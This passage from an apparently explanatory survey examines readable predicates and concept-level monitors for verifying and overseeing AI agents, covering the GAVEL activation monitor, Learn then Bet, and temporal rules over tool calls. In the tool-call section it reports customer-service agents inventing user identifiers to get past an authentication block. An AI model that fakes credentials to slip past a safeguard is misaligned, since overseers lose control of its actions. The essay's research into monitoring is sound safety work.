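Readable proof predicates still have practical advantages. They can draw attention to fragile assumptions about the environment. Someone who sees "c < 7" in the cart's proof may ask what happens when the battery is fuller. In that case the cart enters the room, and the proof holds only because every run starts with c at most 4. That assumption could fail if the warehouse buys a better charger. Readable predicates might also be easier to reuse after the network is retrained, although none of these studies tested that.

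A set of predicates can be hard to understand even when each one is a simple inequality. Anyone can read "tile 3 is at position 4 or higher", but few people could explain why 128 such statements together make a policy safe. A short summary that people can check against their knowledge of the task would be more useful than replacing each inequality with an English phrase.

More seriously, the method needs a formal model of the environment and full access to a small network. Marzari and colleagues note that verifying networks of this type is NP-hard, and that repeatedly splitting the input space can require exponentially many solver calls. Better predicates may avoid many of these calls in practice, but they can't eliminate the exponential worst case.

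Inequalities on single variables also describe some decisions poorly. Suppose x and y are integers from 0 to 9 and the policy brakes whenever x + y ≥ 10. 18 such inequalities, one for every threshold on x and y, are needed to capture exactly when the policy brakes, whereas the predicate "x + y ≥ 10" is enough by itself. Vinzent and colleagues leave more precise descriptions of such decision boundaries to future work. Interpretability could help here because a hidden neuron or probe may already compute the sum.

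### A proposal for combining the two

The loop could start with concepts found by interpretability methods instead of an empty set of predicates, but none of the studies above has tried this. In the closest experiment, Jain and colleagues added a variable for the number of packages to the left of a truck. The variable helped them train safe policies, but they gave it to the policies as an input and didn't test it as a proof predicate.

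The proposed procedure would work as follows:

1. People state the danger and the start condition, using concepts with fixed formulas where necessary.
2. The checker adds a small number of other concepts as initial proof predicates and runs the loop.
3. After a false alarm caused by the policy, the checker looks for a concept that is true of one of the two states to be separated and false of the other. It adds the concept if doing so splits an existing group.
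4. If no concept does, it adds the usual inequalities.

Vinzent and colleagues proved that their loop ends with a correct answer for any initial set of predicates, as long as there are finitely many states, so this guarantee would hold if the loop started from concepts. Step 3 preserves the guarantee because every concept it adds increases the number of groups. Unnecessary concepts could still slow the loop down.

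A fair experiment would compare this procedure with starting from no predicates and with starting from the same number of random predicates, over many seeds. The random predicates are essential because random choices did well in the VeriX experiment. The experiment should also report the share of false alarms that concepts resolve. A high share would mean that the concepts capture distinctions the policy makes. If the checker nearly always fell back on inequalities, the concepts might still be good for stating the claim but would contribute little to its proof.

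Concepts could help most with agents that take images as input. For these agents, witness splitting would compare two pictures and add inequalities about individual pixels, such as "pixel 3,041 is darker than 0.4". These would separate the two pictures but probably few others that differ in the same important way. A concept such as "person ahead" could separate thousands of pictures at once. The checker would still need a model of the camera.

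## Predicates learned from data or proposed by language models

Refinement after failed proofs requires a formal model of the environment and a small network. Other researchers learn predicates from recorded behavior or ask language models to suggest them. Both approaches also work for robots, video games and coding agents. They keep the predicates that score best on a training goal, which is rarely safety.

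### Patterns of active neurons

*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) takes predicates directly from a classifier's hidden neurons. A pattern marks each neuron as "on", "off" or "any". An input matches the pattern if every "on" neuron has a positive output and every "off" neuron outputs zero. A pattern becomes a specification for a class if a verifier proves that the network assigns every matching input to that class.

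The first pattern comes from data. For example, a neuron is "on" if at least 99% of the class's training inputs activate it. This pattern usually fixes more neurons than the proof needs, so the next step is to change as many as possible to "any". A pattern is minimal if changing one more neuron to "any" would make the proof fail.

In the corridor policy, for example, the agent advances in cells 0, 1 and 2, where neuron u is off and neuron v is on. The proof still holds if u is changed to "any", because the agent advances whenever v is on. If v is changed to "any", the pattern also matches cell 3, where the agent waits, so the proof fails. The minimal pattern is therefore "v is on".

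Geng and colleagues tried three ways to search for such patterns. The table gives their results for the digit 0 in a handwriting network with four layers of 256 neurons.

| How the search relaxes the pattern | Neurons still fixed | Verifier calls | Test images that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
| One neuron at a time | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |
| Random groups of neurons | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
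| Using images altered to fool the network | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |

By comparison, the usual specification covers only images whose pixels differ slightly from those of a reference image. Even with the widest margin used in the annual verification competition, such regions contained no test images. Patterns also simplify the solver's search, because each fixed neuron removes one on-or-off choice.

However, if a badly drawn 6 matches the pattern for 0, the network will provably classify it as a 0. Geng and colleagues also accept weaker specifications, whose proofs cover only matching inputs close to a reference input. Some of their patterns may not be minimal, because they kept a neuron fixed whenever the verifier took more than five minutes.

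A list of 480 neuron states has an exact meaning, but people can't tell from it what the states have in common. Geng and colleagues leave translating patterns into readable rules to future work. They also estimated patterns for 8,192 neurons of VGG-19, a large image classifier, but no verifier could check them. These patterns rejected every deliberately altered image in the test, but each matched only about 40% of the training images in its class.

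### Predicates that make plans succeed

Robot planners need predicates because, even when a robot has skills such as picking up a block, searching through every exact position and grip takes too long. The planner instead searches for a sequence of abstract steps and then tries to turn it into real movements.

Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2022), in *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning*, developed a way to learn predicates from 50 to 200 demonstrations. Their block-stacking robot started with "on" and "on table", which were enough to state its goals. It learned four more, which people can recognise as "holding", "not holding", "hand empty" and "nothing above". The method builds candidate predicates from a grammar and searches for the set with the lowest estimated planning time. The estimate uses the demonstrations to judge how likely each abstract plan is to work. On new tasks, this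 method did substantially better than choosing predicates by how well they predict the next state.

A vocabulary chosen this way can leave out predicates needed for a safety claim. If nobody gets in the robot's way during the demonstrations, the predicate "a person is near" doesn't make planning faster, so the selection criterion doesn't favor keeping it.

The learned model also can't serve as a safety proof. Silver and colleagues require only that each abstract step be possible from at least one real state, so an abstract plan may fail, and the planner then tries another. A safety proof needs an over-approximation, which must include every real transition. If a planning model contains no path to an accident, the reason may be that the demonstrations never came near one. Engineers could still keep the learned predicates and replace the learned transitions with ones computed by a solver, as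 in the method of Vinzent and colleagues.

Learned predicates can be harder to recognise than "holding". *Continual learning and refinement of causal models through dynamic predicate invention* (2026) describes a system that invents a predicate, p₂, and uses it in its rules for both movement and death. The paper treats this as interpretable because the rules are explicit logic, but people still have to work out from them what p₂ means. *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025) presents a method that learns each predicate as a neural function, so it doesn't need a list of candidates, but a solver would then have to represent those functions too.

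### Predicates proposed by vision-language models

A vision-language model can both name predicates and evaluate them. In *From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), the model receives images from fewer than 15 demonstrations and proposes predicates that might matter, such as "no objects on top of the table". The same model then labels each predicate true or false in every image, and a search keeps those that make planning efficient. A Boston Dynamics Spot robot used the selected predicates to clean up in rooms it had not seen in training.

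Two details of the readout would cause trouble in a safety proof. First, the model can answer "unknown", which Athalye and colleagues treat as false. This would be dangerous for "a person is near", because an unclear image would count as an empty aisle. Second, after the first step, the model also receives the previous image, its previous labels and the action taken. The same image can then get different labels depending on what came before, so the readout is not strictly a predicate of the current image. *ExoPredicator* (2025) instead has the model translate its proposed predicates into Python code, which gives them fixed definitions, but the paper simplifies the perception problem.

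*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard et al., 2025) uses failed actions to decide when a new predicate is necessary. The robot starts without predicates and tries out its skills. Suppose it stacks an object successfully once and fails another time, although its model predicted success both times. The system shows both cases to GPT-5 and asks for a predicate that distinguishes them. It keeps the proposed predicate only if the predicate helps explain the whole record of attempts. This resembles refinement after a spurious counterexample, except that the evidence comes from trying actions instead of from a solver.

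Once the system has resolved every such conflict, its model's predictions of whether the skill would succeed provably match the outcomes of all recorded attempts. A second theorem states that if the set of candidate models is finite and GPT-5's labels are correct, the average error on new attempts approaches zero as the robot collects more data. This again limits the average error, not the worst case.

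In a simulated kitchen, the system solved 74% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, and it recognised every impossible task as impossible. The last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that finds almost no plans will rarely find a false one. A version that explored at random also recognised every impossible task, but it solved only 4% of the easy tasks and none of the hard ones. On a real robot arm, the full system recognised impossible tasks in two thirds of attempts. Yang and colleagues call a model sound if its plans turn out as predicted, but such a model could still miss a route to an accident.

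### Learning what "close by" means

The methods above choose which predicates to use. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with a fixed list of predicate names and learns what each one should mean in a particular Atari game. For example, "left of the ladder" in Kangaroo should apply only if the player is on the same platform as the ladder, while in Seaquest a diver can be to the player's right at any depth.

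A language model first writes a short Python function for each relation. GRAIL then trains a small network that takes the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects and returns a number between 0 and 1. Training minimises

L = L_agent + (1 − γt/T)·c·L_align

where L_agent is low when the agent earns a high reward, and L_align measures how far the network's output departs from the Python function over a 49 × 49 grid of distances. The constant c sets the importance of agreement, and t counts training steps up to T. If γ = 1, the pressure to agree disappears by the end of training.

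The table gives average scores in simplified games without enemies. The language model in these versions was Claude 4 Sonnet.

| Where the relations come from | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 3,683 | 983 |
| Language model, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| Reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| Language model and reward (GRAIL) | 3,625 | 981 |

GRAIL matched the experts' relations in both games, although in Seaquest the reward alone was nearly enough to do so. In Kangaroo, performance improved as the relations moved away from the language model's definitions. Some of the changes make sense. For example, in a skiing game, "left of the flag" came to mean left of a flag the player has not yet reached, which is when steering matters.

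Reward can also distort a relation. In some Kangaroo runs, "on the ladder" became biased towards the top platform, probably because reaching it earns a large reward. "Left of the ladder" was sometimes true for a ladder on another platform. If engineers trained the cart's "near" in this way and rewarded fast deliveries, it could come to exclude some people at risk. This would be dangerous if "near" were a claim predicate, though harmless if it were only a proof predicate.

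These errors are unusually easy to find. Each relation depends on only two numbers, so people can plot its entire output and compare it with what they meant. Nobody can do this for a probe that reads thousands of activations. Shindo and colleagues still rely on humans or other programs for the list of relations, the rules and the objects' positions. In the full games, the agent also has an ordinary neural policy that can take over from the rules, so a proof about the rules alone would not cover everything the agent does.

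### Rules over a coding agent's visible steps

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies learned predicates to a language-model agent to stop runs that are likely to fail and so save computation. The agent used Ministral 3 8B, a small model, to attempt the 300 software repairs in the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. The paper uses 180 runs to learn the rules and 120 to test them.

Given descriptions of common failures, a language model proposed predicates about the agent's log, such as "this tool call failed" or "the agent has repeated an earlier action". A program then varied the thresholds and time windows over fixed grids, producing versions such as "at least eight repeated failed actions in the last 50 steps". This gave 2,678 predicates, or 5,356 with their negations.

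The monitor fires at a step if any of its rules is true, and a rule is true if all of its predicates are. The search looked for rules that fire on most steps of failed runs and on fewer steps of successful ones. From each of 20 random starts, it repeatedly added or removed a rule or predicate. The best set it found had seven rules and ten predicates. From step 50 onwards, the share of steps so far at which the monitor had fired stayed at or below 0.68 in 31 of the 34 successful training runs and at or above 0.88 in 59 of the 146 failed ones.

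### When the evidence is strong enough to stop

A single firing is weak evidence, so the monitor adds up evidence over the run. The evidence E starts at 1 and changes at each step as follows:

Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ · exp(λXₜ) / (1 − p + p·exp(λ))

Xₜ is 1 if the monitor fires and 0 if it doesn't. The reference rate p is 0.78, halfway between 0.68 and 0.88, and λ is about 0.328. With these values, E is multiplied by 1.065 when the monitor fires and by 0.768 when it doesn't. The monitor stops the agent if E is at least 100 at any step from 50 onwards.

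E behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the monitor will fire at more than 78% of steps. Each firing multiplies E by about 1.065, and each silent step multiplies it by about 0.768. If the true chance of firing is exactly 78%, the bet is fair, because 0.78 × 1.065 + 0.22 × 0.768 is about 1. If the chance never exceeds 78%, whatever has happened so far, the probability that E ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. One silent step cancels about four firings, so E grows in the long run only if the monitor fires at more than about 81% of steps. If the monitor fires at every step, E passes 100 at step 73.

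The monitor stopped 29 of the 98 test runs that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded. It saved 34.5% of the tokens, but the agent solved 19 tasks instead of 22, so tokens per solved task fell by about 24%. The false-alarm rate was 13.6%, but with only 22 successful runs, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 35%.

Chen and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the false-alarm rate for future runs and checked the proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The limit depends on future runs resembling the recorded ones and on the learned monitor changing little when some training runs are swapped for others. With only 34 successful runs, the limit is also loose. Even if the monitor didn't change at all, the paper's simplified formula would put the limit no lower than about 36% at 95% confidence.

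Because the rules are written in plain terms, people can work out what they do, which is sometimes surprising. One rule fires when the agent has repeated fewer than two actions in its first 50 steps and has not yet accumulated 32 repeated failures. In any run with at most one repetition in those 50 steps, this rule fires at every step up to step 73, and the monitor then stops the agent, so it acts only as a 73-step limit on such runs. Another rule fires during the first twelve steps of every run because its time window is not yet full, and the program counts an unfilled window as a sign of trouble.

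The step limit explains one of the false alarms. The agent had corrected a file-permission setting by step 19, but the monitor stopped it at step 73. The evidence rose in the same way in a failing run, where the agent kept trying to replace text that wasn't in the file. Chen and colleagues compared their monitor only with letting every run finish, so an ordinary step limit might have saved a similar amount.

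### What an agent does and what it computes

The predicates in Learn then Bet describe an agent's log, whereas a probe or a sparse-autoencoder feature describes its activations. A log predicate is better when the claim is about something the log records directly. For example, "the agent repeated a failed command" has an exact meaning, and anyone with the log can check it without access to the model. The definition also stays the same if the company replaces the model, although the company would have to retest the learned rules and thresholds.

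When a fact is already available in a database, reading it from a model's activations can introduce errors for no benefit. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) trained probes on language models that write plans. The probes recovered simple facts such as "the arm is empty" quite well but did much worse on facts such as where each package is. The paper takes this as a sign that the models represent the world only partially, though it notes that uneven training labels may explain some of the difference.

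Log predicates can still have misleading names. Learn then Bet detects "difficulty" by searching the agent's written reasoning for words such as "stuck" and "confused". An agent can be stuck without writing any of these words, so this predicate needs the same accuracy tests as a probe.

The more serious limitation is that a log predicate can't detect harm until the agent does something recognisable. Learn then Bet never stops a run before step 50, which is reasonable for saving tokens but wouldn't stop an agent from deleting a database at step 10. A simple check on each command before it runs could block that deletion. That check would help less if the agent added a security flaw that looked like an ordinary edit, because the log might contain nothing unusual until someone exploited the flaw.

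Activations may contain earlier evidence, such as the route the Sokoban agent represented before it moved. But as Gao found, such evidence doesn't help if a monitor can't use it at an acceptable false-alarm rate.

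## Concept-level checks that give evidence short of proof

Finding no violations in an abstract model proves an agent safe only if the model contains every transition the real agent can make (premise 5). A solver can guarantee this for a small network in a task with known rules. For other agents, engineers can estimate the model from recorded runs, as Le and colleagues did for simulated navigation and insulin dosing. They can also check each run as it happens, without an abstract model, as GAVEL does for language models. Both methods use readable concepts and avoid putting the whole network into a solver, but neither can show that an agent is safe in runs nobody has seen.

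### A readable graph built from recorded runs

Researchers first built such graphs to explain policies. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, summarised a policy as a Markov chain, which is a set of abstract states with a probability for each move between them. They built it from observed transitions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes later methods, including one that puts all states satisfying the same predicates into one node. Le and colleagues took an existing method called CAPS and used its graph for verification:

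1. Cluster similar states from the recorded runs. Each cluster becomes a node.
2. Label the nodes with predicates that people have defined, such as "left of the risk area".
3. Count how often the policy moves from one node to another, and use these frequencies as transition probabilities.
4. Estimate the risk at each node, and mark the node unsafe if the estimate is above a threshold.
5. Give the graph to Storm, a model checker for systems that involve chance.

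Because the clustering comes before the labels, a label can describe a mixture. For example, one node in a navigation task is labelled "near the start or left to risk area". People can read this label, but it doesn't define the node the way a set of predicates defines an abstract state in Vinzent and colleagues' method.

Storm checks a temporal property, which is a statement about the order of events. Here it has the form

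P ≥ p [ ¬unsafe U goal ]

where U means "until". The property says that, with probability at least p, the agent reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state first.

The word "unsafe" in this formula also depends on an estimate. A network called a risk critic learns to predict the expected total

c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

where cₜ is the safety cost at step t and γ is a discount that gives later costs less weight. A violation in the graph is therefore a path to states that the critic considers dangerous. In the navigation example, the agent starts at a node with an estimated risk of −0.5, moves northeast to one with 0.99, and then moves east into the risk area, where the estimate is 1.0. Le and colleagues define costs as never negative, so the first estimate must be wrong by at least 0.5, unless their program scores costs differently.

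### Whether a violation in the graph is real

Le and colleagues claim too much when they conclude "with certainty" that the policy is unsafe if Storm finds a violation. In the corridor example, an agent that starts in cell 0 stops in cell 3 and waits there forever. Suppose the recordings also include a test in which an engineer placed the agent in cell 4 and it advanced into cell 5. The clustering merges cells 3 and 4 into one node, "near the edge". In the 100 recorded steps from this node, the agent waits 99 times and falls once.

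The graph now gives the agent a 1% chance of falling at every step it spends near the edge. Over 100 such steps, the chance of a fall is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With no limit on the number of steps, the graph predicts a certain fall. But the real agent never falls if it starts in cell 0. The graph's path from cell 0 to a fall joins the beginning of one run to the end of another, and replaying it from cell 0 would reveal the mistake.

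Le and colleagues found that their graph preserved the policy's action in 83% of nodes in the navigation task, 51% in a maze and 37% in the insulin task. The insulin graph therefore misstates the policy's action in nearly two thirds of its nodes, so a violation found there is only a reason to investigate. A simpler clustering method preserved the action less often in all three tasks. With that method, Storm found two violations in the navigation task and none in the others, compared with 5 to 11 per task with CAPS. CAPS's better match to the policy's actions counts in its favour, but its higher number of violations is weaker evidence because spurious violations would also raise the count.

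A single replay can disprove a claim that something never happens, but not a claim about its probability. If the property allows 5% of runs to fail, one failed replay is consistent with it. Fifteen failures in 100 independent replays would be strong evidence against it, because a policy with a 5% failure rate would fail that often in fewer than one in a thousand such tests.

### Searching for violations the graph missed

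When Storm finds no violation, Le and colleagues search for one in the simulator. The search starts from the recorded states with the highest estimated risk and lets the policy act. At each step, five networks encode the current state and action. If the networks disagree strongly, the recordings probably contain few situations like this one. If they agree, the method makes the state less familiar by moving it in a direction that worsens the agent's predictions of its own reward. The search records a violation when the risk critic's estimate exceeds a threshold.

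For comparison, Le and colleagues also ran their search where Storm had already found violations. With 100 runs per task, their search found 94 violations in the maze and 86 in the navigation task. In the insulin task, a rival method that looks only for high risk found 100, more than their search did. However, the rival method's violations were much closer to the recorded data, with an average distance of 5.8 compared with more than 49 for their search. Le and colleagues interpret a large distance as novelty, but it could also mean that the search has altered a simulated patient into a condition that no real patient could have.

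A violation found in this search also may not be a real accident, because the critic only predicts danger and the method may have changed the state during the search. To confirm a violation, engineers would need a run that begins in a permitted start state, follows the policy's own actions and ends in actual harm. This should be easy to test, since the simulator is already available.

The clearest evidence about results that show no violations comes from an experiment with a safety shield, which hands control to a more cautious policy when the critic's estimate is too high. With the shield on, Storm found no violations in the maze or the navigation task, but the search found 63 and 57 respectively. Le and colleagues conclude that a shielded policy can wrongly pass the formal check. The shield and the search also use the same critic, so if the critic misses a danger, the shield won't prevent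 it and the search won't report it.

### What the statistical guarantee assumes

The paper also has a theorem, which states that the probability of the whole procedure missing a violation is at most δ. It assumes that:

- the graph over-approximates what the agent can reach, so that every unsafe run either appears in the graph or begins in a node marked as high-risk;
- the critic's error is at most a fixed amount for every state and action;
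- the five networks recognise unfamiliar situations, with a probability of failure of at most δ.

Recorded runs can't guarantee the first assumption. If a dangerous transition occurs in one run out of 200, 100 recorded runs have about a 61% chance of missing it. An unsafe run could still meet the assumption by starting in a high-risk node, but the agent in the navigation example started at a node with very low estimated risk and still ended up in the risk area. If the recordings had lacked that path, its run would have violated the assumption.

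The assumption about the critic is as demanding as premise 2, because it covers every state, including states unlike any in the training data. Even if the five networks would detect that a situation is unfamiliar, as assumed, the search still has to visit that situation. The search has a limited number of starting states and steps, but the bound includes neither number.

A simpler test gives a weaker result that is easier to defend. If 100 independent runs from realistic start states all end safely, the failure rate is below about 3% at 95% confidence. This bound requires no assumptions about a graph or a critic, and more runs tighten it, but it applies only to the conditions tested. The graph is still useful for deciding where to look for failures and for explaining them.

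### Why there is no model of a language-model agent to check

For a language-model agent, even estimating a graph is difficult. The agent's state includes the whole conversation and everything its tools can reach. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. No one can write a transition rule for the messages that other people will send the agent, either.

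Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of LLM agents. They found that checks made before a run mostly require a finite workflow, in which developers have fixed in advance the steps and which step may follow which. The checker AgentProof can then show, for example, that no path leads to a payment without passing through human approval. It takes less than a second on workflows with up to 5,000 steps. More than half of the 18 workflows in its test failed a policy that required a human checkpoint.

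This is a proof about every path through the workflow, as long as the software prevents the agent from leaving it. The proof doesn't cover what the language model writes within a step. Most deployed agents also choose their steps as they go, so they have no fixed workflow to check. According to Dantas and colleagues, existing systems can verify plans of about 5 to 30 actions, while a software task may require hundreds.

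ProbGuard, one system in the survey, estimates a Markov chain from an agent's recorded runs, much as Le and colleagues do, and uses it to warn when a violation becomes likely. In driving tests, it warned up to 15.84 seconds before a violation without any false alarms. With household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by about 65%, and the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks. Like any estimated chain, it depends on the recorded runs resembling future ones.

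The more common approach is to monitor one run at a time, as Learn then Bet does when it stops agents that are likely to fail. Such a monitor doesn't need premise 5, but it supports a much weaker claim. If it raises no alarm, that shows only that its readouts have not matched any rule so far.

### How GAVEL reads concepts from a language model

GAVEL applies rules to 23 concepts, which Rozenfeld and colleagues call cognitive elements. Some describe what the model tells the user to do, such as "buy" or "download/install". Others describe the model's task ("build trust"), its behaviour ("threaten" or "masquerade as human") or the topic ("taxation" or "payment tools").

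To train the readouts, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write 300 short texts for each element, such as "You will regret this unless you pay me" for "threaten." They then asked the monitored model to think about making threats while revising the sentence, and recorded its activations as it wrote. This produced more accurate readouts than having the model read the sentence. A small recurrent network learned to recognise the elements from these activations, taking five tokens at a time. It gives each element its own probability, so it can detect several at once.

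The readouts' accuracy also depended on which activations they were trained on. Readouts trained on the outputs of the model's attention layers detected 95.5% of misuse on average, compared with 82.3% for those trained on another part of each layer. On a set of harmless conversations, the attention readouts had a false-alarm rate of 1.0%, compared with 20.4% for the others.

The readouts also worked on ordinary dialogues that contained no instruction to think about threats, which suggests they had learned to recognise threats and not just the instruction. Although the training texts were in English, the rules caught 86% to 98% of misuse in Spanish and Mandarin across four categories, with false-alarm rates of at most 2%, so the readouts don't depend on particular English words. This is good evidence of generalisation, but it covers complete rules and not the accuracy of each element.

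### What the phishing rule actually checks

In its logical form, GAVEL's phishing rule is

create content AND (click/enter OR provide/give OR personal information)

The readable version in the paper differs slightly from the formula. It uses "grant" where the formula uses "provide/give", although "grant/approve" is a separate element. It also describes personal information as something the model directs people to hand over, whereas the list of elements defines it as a topic. Someone who approved the readable version would therefore have approved a different rule from the one in the formula.

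The difference matters if a user asks for an article about protecting personal data. The formula is true because the model creates content about personal information, but the readable version should not apply because the article doesn't ask readers for any data. The rule for election propaganda is similarly broad, because it fires whenever the model creates content about electoral politics. A company may want to block all such content, but the name "propaganda" doesn't describe that policy.

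The rules also depend on a time window. GAVEL treats an element as present if its readout has been true anywhere in the last N tokens, and in the experiments N usually covered the whole conversation. A window this long allows a rule to catch a scam that develops over many messages, but it also allows the rule to combine unrelated passages. The tax-scam rule requires "threaten" and "taxation", so it could fire if a user asks about a tax return and later asks for a story in which a villain threatens someone.

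A long window also gives rare errors more chances to occur. Suppose a conversation has 400 five-token segments, and each readout is falsely true on one segment in 2,000. Each element then has about an 18% chance of being falsely detected somewhere in the conversation. If errors in different elements are independent, a rule that needs two specific elements fires by mistake in about 3% of conversations. A rule like the phishing formula, which has three alternatives for its second part, does so in about 8%. A shorter window would reduce these errors but miss more scams that develop slowly.

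### Results on constructed and ordinary conversations

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on nine kinds of misuse, using Mistral-7B as the monitored model. For each kind, GPT-4.1 wrote 100 conversations that showed the misuse and 500 harmless ones on a closely related topic. The researchers compared GAVEL with a classifier they trained to recognise the nine categories directly from activations. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of misuse caught and the share of harmless conversations passed.

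| Misuse | Category classifier: false alarms | Category classifier: balanced accuracy | GAVEL: false alarms | GAVEL: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 35% | 0.82 | 0% | 0.97 |
| SQL injection (attacks on databases) | 3% | 0.97 | 0% | 0.94 |
| Encouraging delusions | 7% | 0.93 | 0% | 0.95 |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | 3% | 0.98 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Election propaganda | 12% | 0.75 | 2% | 0.98 |
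| Racism | 2% | 0.95 | 0% | 0.99 |
| Tax-authority scam | 1% | 0.99 | 2% | 0.92 |
| Romance scam | 0% | 0.98 | 0% | 1.00 |
| E-commerce scam | 0% | 0.89 | 0% | 0.95 |

GAVEL had higher balanced accuracy than the category classifier in seven categories and lower in two. The largest gap in balanced accuracy was for election propaganda, at 0.98 against 0.75. The largest gap in false alarms was for phishing, where the category classifier flagged more than a third of the harmless conversations. Rozenfeld and colleagues explain this by arguing that detectors trained on whole misuse conversations pick up irrelevant patterns. But they trained this classifier only on misuse, so it was never trained to distinguish a phishing email from an ordinary one. A classifier also trained on harmless conversations would be a stronger comparison.

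GAVEL's false-alarm rates also vary across the paper's experiments. For e-commerce scams, the rate was zero in this comparison but 4% and 14% in two others.

GAVEL lost its advantage in false alarms on ordinary conversations that its developers had not constructed for the test. On UltraChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, it raised false alarms on 8.8%, compared with about 3% for the category classifier. On DialogueSum, a collection of everyday dialogues, the rates were 0.8% and about zero. Some of the increase in GAVEL's false alarms may come from applying all nine rules to the same conversation. If each rule independently had a false-alarm rate of 1%, at least one would fire in 8.6% of conversations.

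The false-alarm rate matters because most conversations are harmless. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves misuse and GAVEL catches 95% of those cases. With a false-alarm rate of 8.8%, only about one alarm in 90 would be real. With the 0.4% average from the table, about one in five would be. A company could tolerate the higher rate if an alarm only triggered a second, more careful check, but not if it ended the conversation.

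The obvious alternative is a monitor that reads only text. Rozenfeld and colleagues gave GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, a description of each kind of misuse. GPT-4 caught between 85% and 99% of cases, depending on the category, and GAVEL caught between 86% and 100%. Reading activations therefore had no clear advantage in detecting open misuse, although it was fast, adding less than 1% to the time needed per token. When people tried to hide the misuse, GAVEL's detection rates held up much better than GPT-4's in most tests.

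GAVEL did better on a subtler task, in which the model worked self-promotion into medical advice. It detected 73% of these conversations, compared with 24% for GPT-4. Its rule flagged conversations that combined "build trust" with a health topic. Honest medical advice may also combine the two, so this result is convincing only if the rule does not flag such advice.

### Rules over tool calls

Rules can also refer to an agent's logged actions instead of its activations. A temporal rule might forbid an agent from opening a customer's records before authenticating the customer.

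Agent-C, another system in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, enforces temporal rules while the model writes a tool call. If the call would break a rule, the system makes the model produce one that complies. This raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100%, and its task completion rate rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. But such a system can't judge actions the agent hasn't generated yet. Full compliance also means only that the agent followed the written rules.

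In another study in the survey, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions by customer-service agents, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. When blocked, the agents often invented user identifiers to get past authentication. An exact record of an identifier doesn't show that it is genuine. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence for both systems as very low, because each result comes from one or two studies in a narrow setting.

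Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, applied temporal rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions try to mislead an agent. One rule was

□ ∀a. (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

which says that every destructive action must have an earlier approval. Together with four similar rules, it flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. The AgentDojo runs contain no approvals, because the user speaks only once, at the start. The rules therefore fired on every risky action, whether or not it was legitimate. On these attacks, they gave a warning before the final harmful call 52.4% of the time.

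Using more of the history reduced false alarms but also lowered detection. In the banking runs, a legitimate transfer and a fraudulent one can involve the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. They differ in whether the recipient's account appeared in the past transactions. With a rule that flagged only transfers to accounts not in those transactions, false alarms fell from 11 to 6 of 25 harmless runs, and detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%.

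Even these predicates can be inexact. The log records each tool's name, but a rule about "destructive" actions also needs a readout that sorts tools into classes. Kekatos and colleagues sorted them by searching for keywords in the names, and the result matched a person's classification for 87% of 54 tools. An early version treated the letters "ack" as a sign of approval, so it matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. Still, an agent usually has few enough tools that people can check every classification by hand, which they can't do for every activation vector.

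Tool-call rules are weakest when the harm lies in the meaning of the text. On R-Judge, a collection of agent records that includes privacy leaks and dangerous advice, the five rules flagged 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones. Unless a rule also examines the message text, it treats a "send email" call the same whether the message is a greeting or a threat. GAVEL's "threaten" readout is meant to detect that difference.

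A monitor could combine the two kinds of rule, for example by pausing a payment only if the recipient is new and GAVEL has detected signs of a scam. If one harmless conversation in ten included a payment to a new recipient, and GAVEL's false alarms were independent of such payments, the false-alarm rate would fall from 8.8% to about 0.9%. The combined rule would miss any scam in which the victim sends the money without using the agent's tools, so the monitor would need a separate rule for those.

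## What makes a vocabulary adequate for a safety claim

Whether a vocabulary is adequate depends on the claim, its scope and the method people use to support it. The warehouse cart's "near" readout might be good enough to trigger a warning light but too unreliable for a proof that the cart never hits anyone. It might also work by day but fail at night.

### Covering the hazard

A vocabulary is adequate for a safety claim only if it can express a condition that is true in every harmful state. Let U be the set of harmful states and ψ a formula built from the concepts. If ψ is true throughout U, a claim that ψ never becomes true covers the hazard. ψ can match U exactly only if no harmful state has the same concept values as a harmless one.

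Suppose the cart's operator writes ψ as "near and fast". A slow cart can still crush someone against a wall, but ψ is false in that state. The operator could change ψ to "near and moving", but the cart would then have to stop whenever anyone came within two metres, so it might never deliver anything in a busy aisle. Adding the concept "between the cart and a wall" would let the operator forbid the crushing case and still allow the cart to move slowly past people.

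A small vocabulary can therefore often cover a hazard if people accept ruling out a lot of harmless behaviour too. But the operator has to think of the crushing case first, and won't find it by analysing the network.

### Limiting missed cases

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a readout's errors in dangerous states. If a person is near the cart in one camera frame out of 1,000, a readout that always outputs "nobody near" is right 99.9% of the time but misses every person. A safety claim depends instead on the miss rate, the share of frames with a person near the cart in which the readout fails to detect them.

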